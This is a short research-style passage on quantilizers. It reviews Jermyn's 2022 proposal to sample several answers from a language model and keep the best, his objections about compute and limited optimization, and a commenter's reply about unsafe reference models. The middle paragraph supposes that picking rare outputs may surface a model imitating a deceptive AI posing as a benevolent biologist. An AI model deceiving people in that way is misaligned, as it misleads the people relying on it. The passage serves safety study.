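Nobody appears to have proposed using a logit mixture as a quantilizer's reference distribution. Much of the discussion of quantilizers has taken place on LessWrong, whose *Quantilization* index page lists 19 posts, none with a title that suggests mixing models. The page describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

The closest proposal, from Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), uses a single model. Jermyn suggests prompting a language model to describe how a good person would accomplish a task, sampling several answers and keeping the best. He doubts that this achieves much, because selecting the best of 100 answers provides only log2(100) ≈ 6.6 bits of optimization, and he thinks a larger model or longer training might be a better use of the computing power. He also worries that selecting rarer outputs makes it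 more likely that the model is imitating something dangerous, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and well-meaning biologist.

A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers, not safer than the model they sample from, and that an unsafe reference is the bigger problem. Mixing in a tuned model is one way to address that problem, but it doesn't address Jermyn's objection about compute, because mixing logits requires running both models for every draw.
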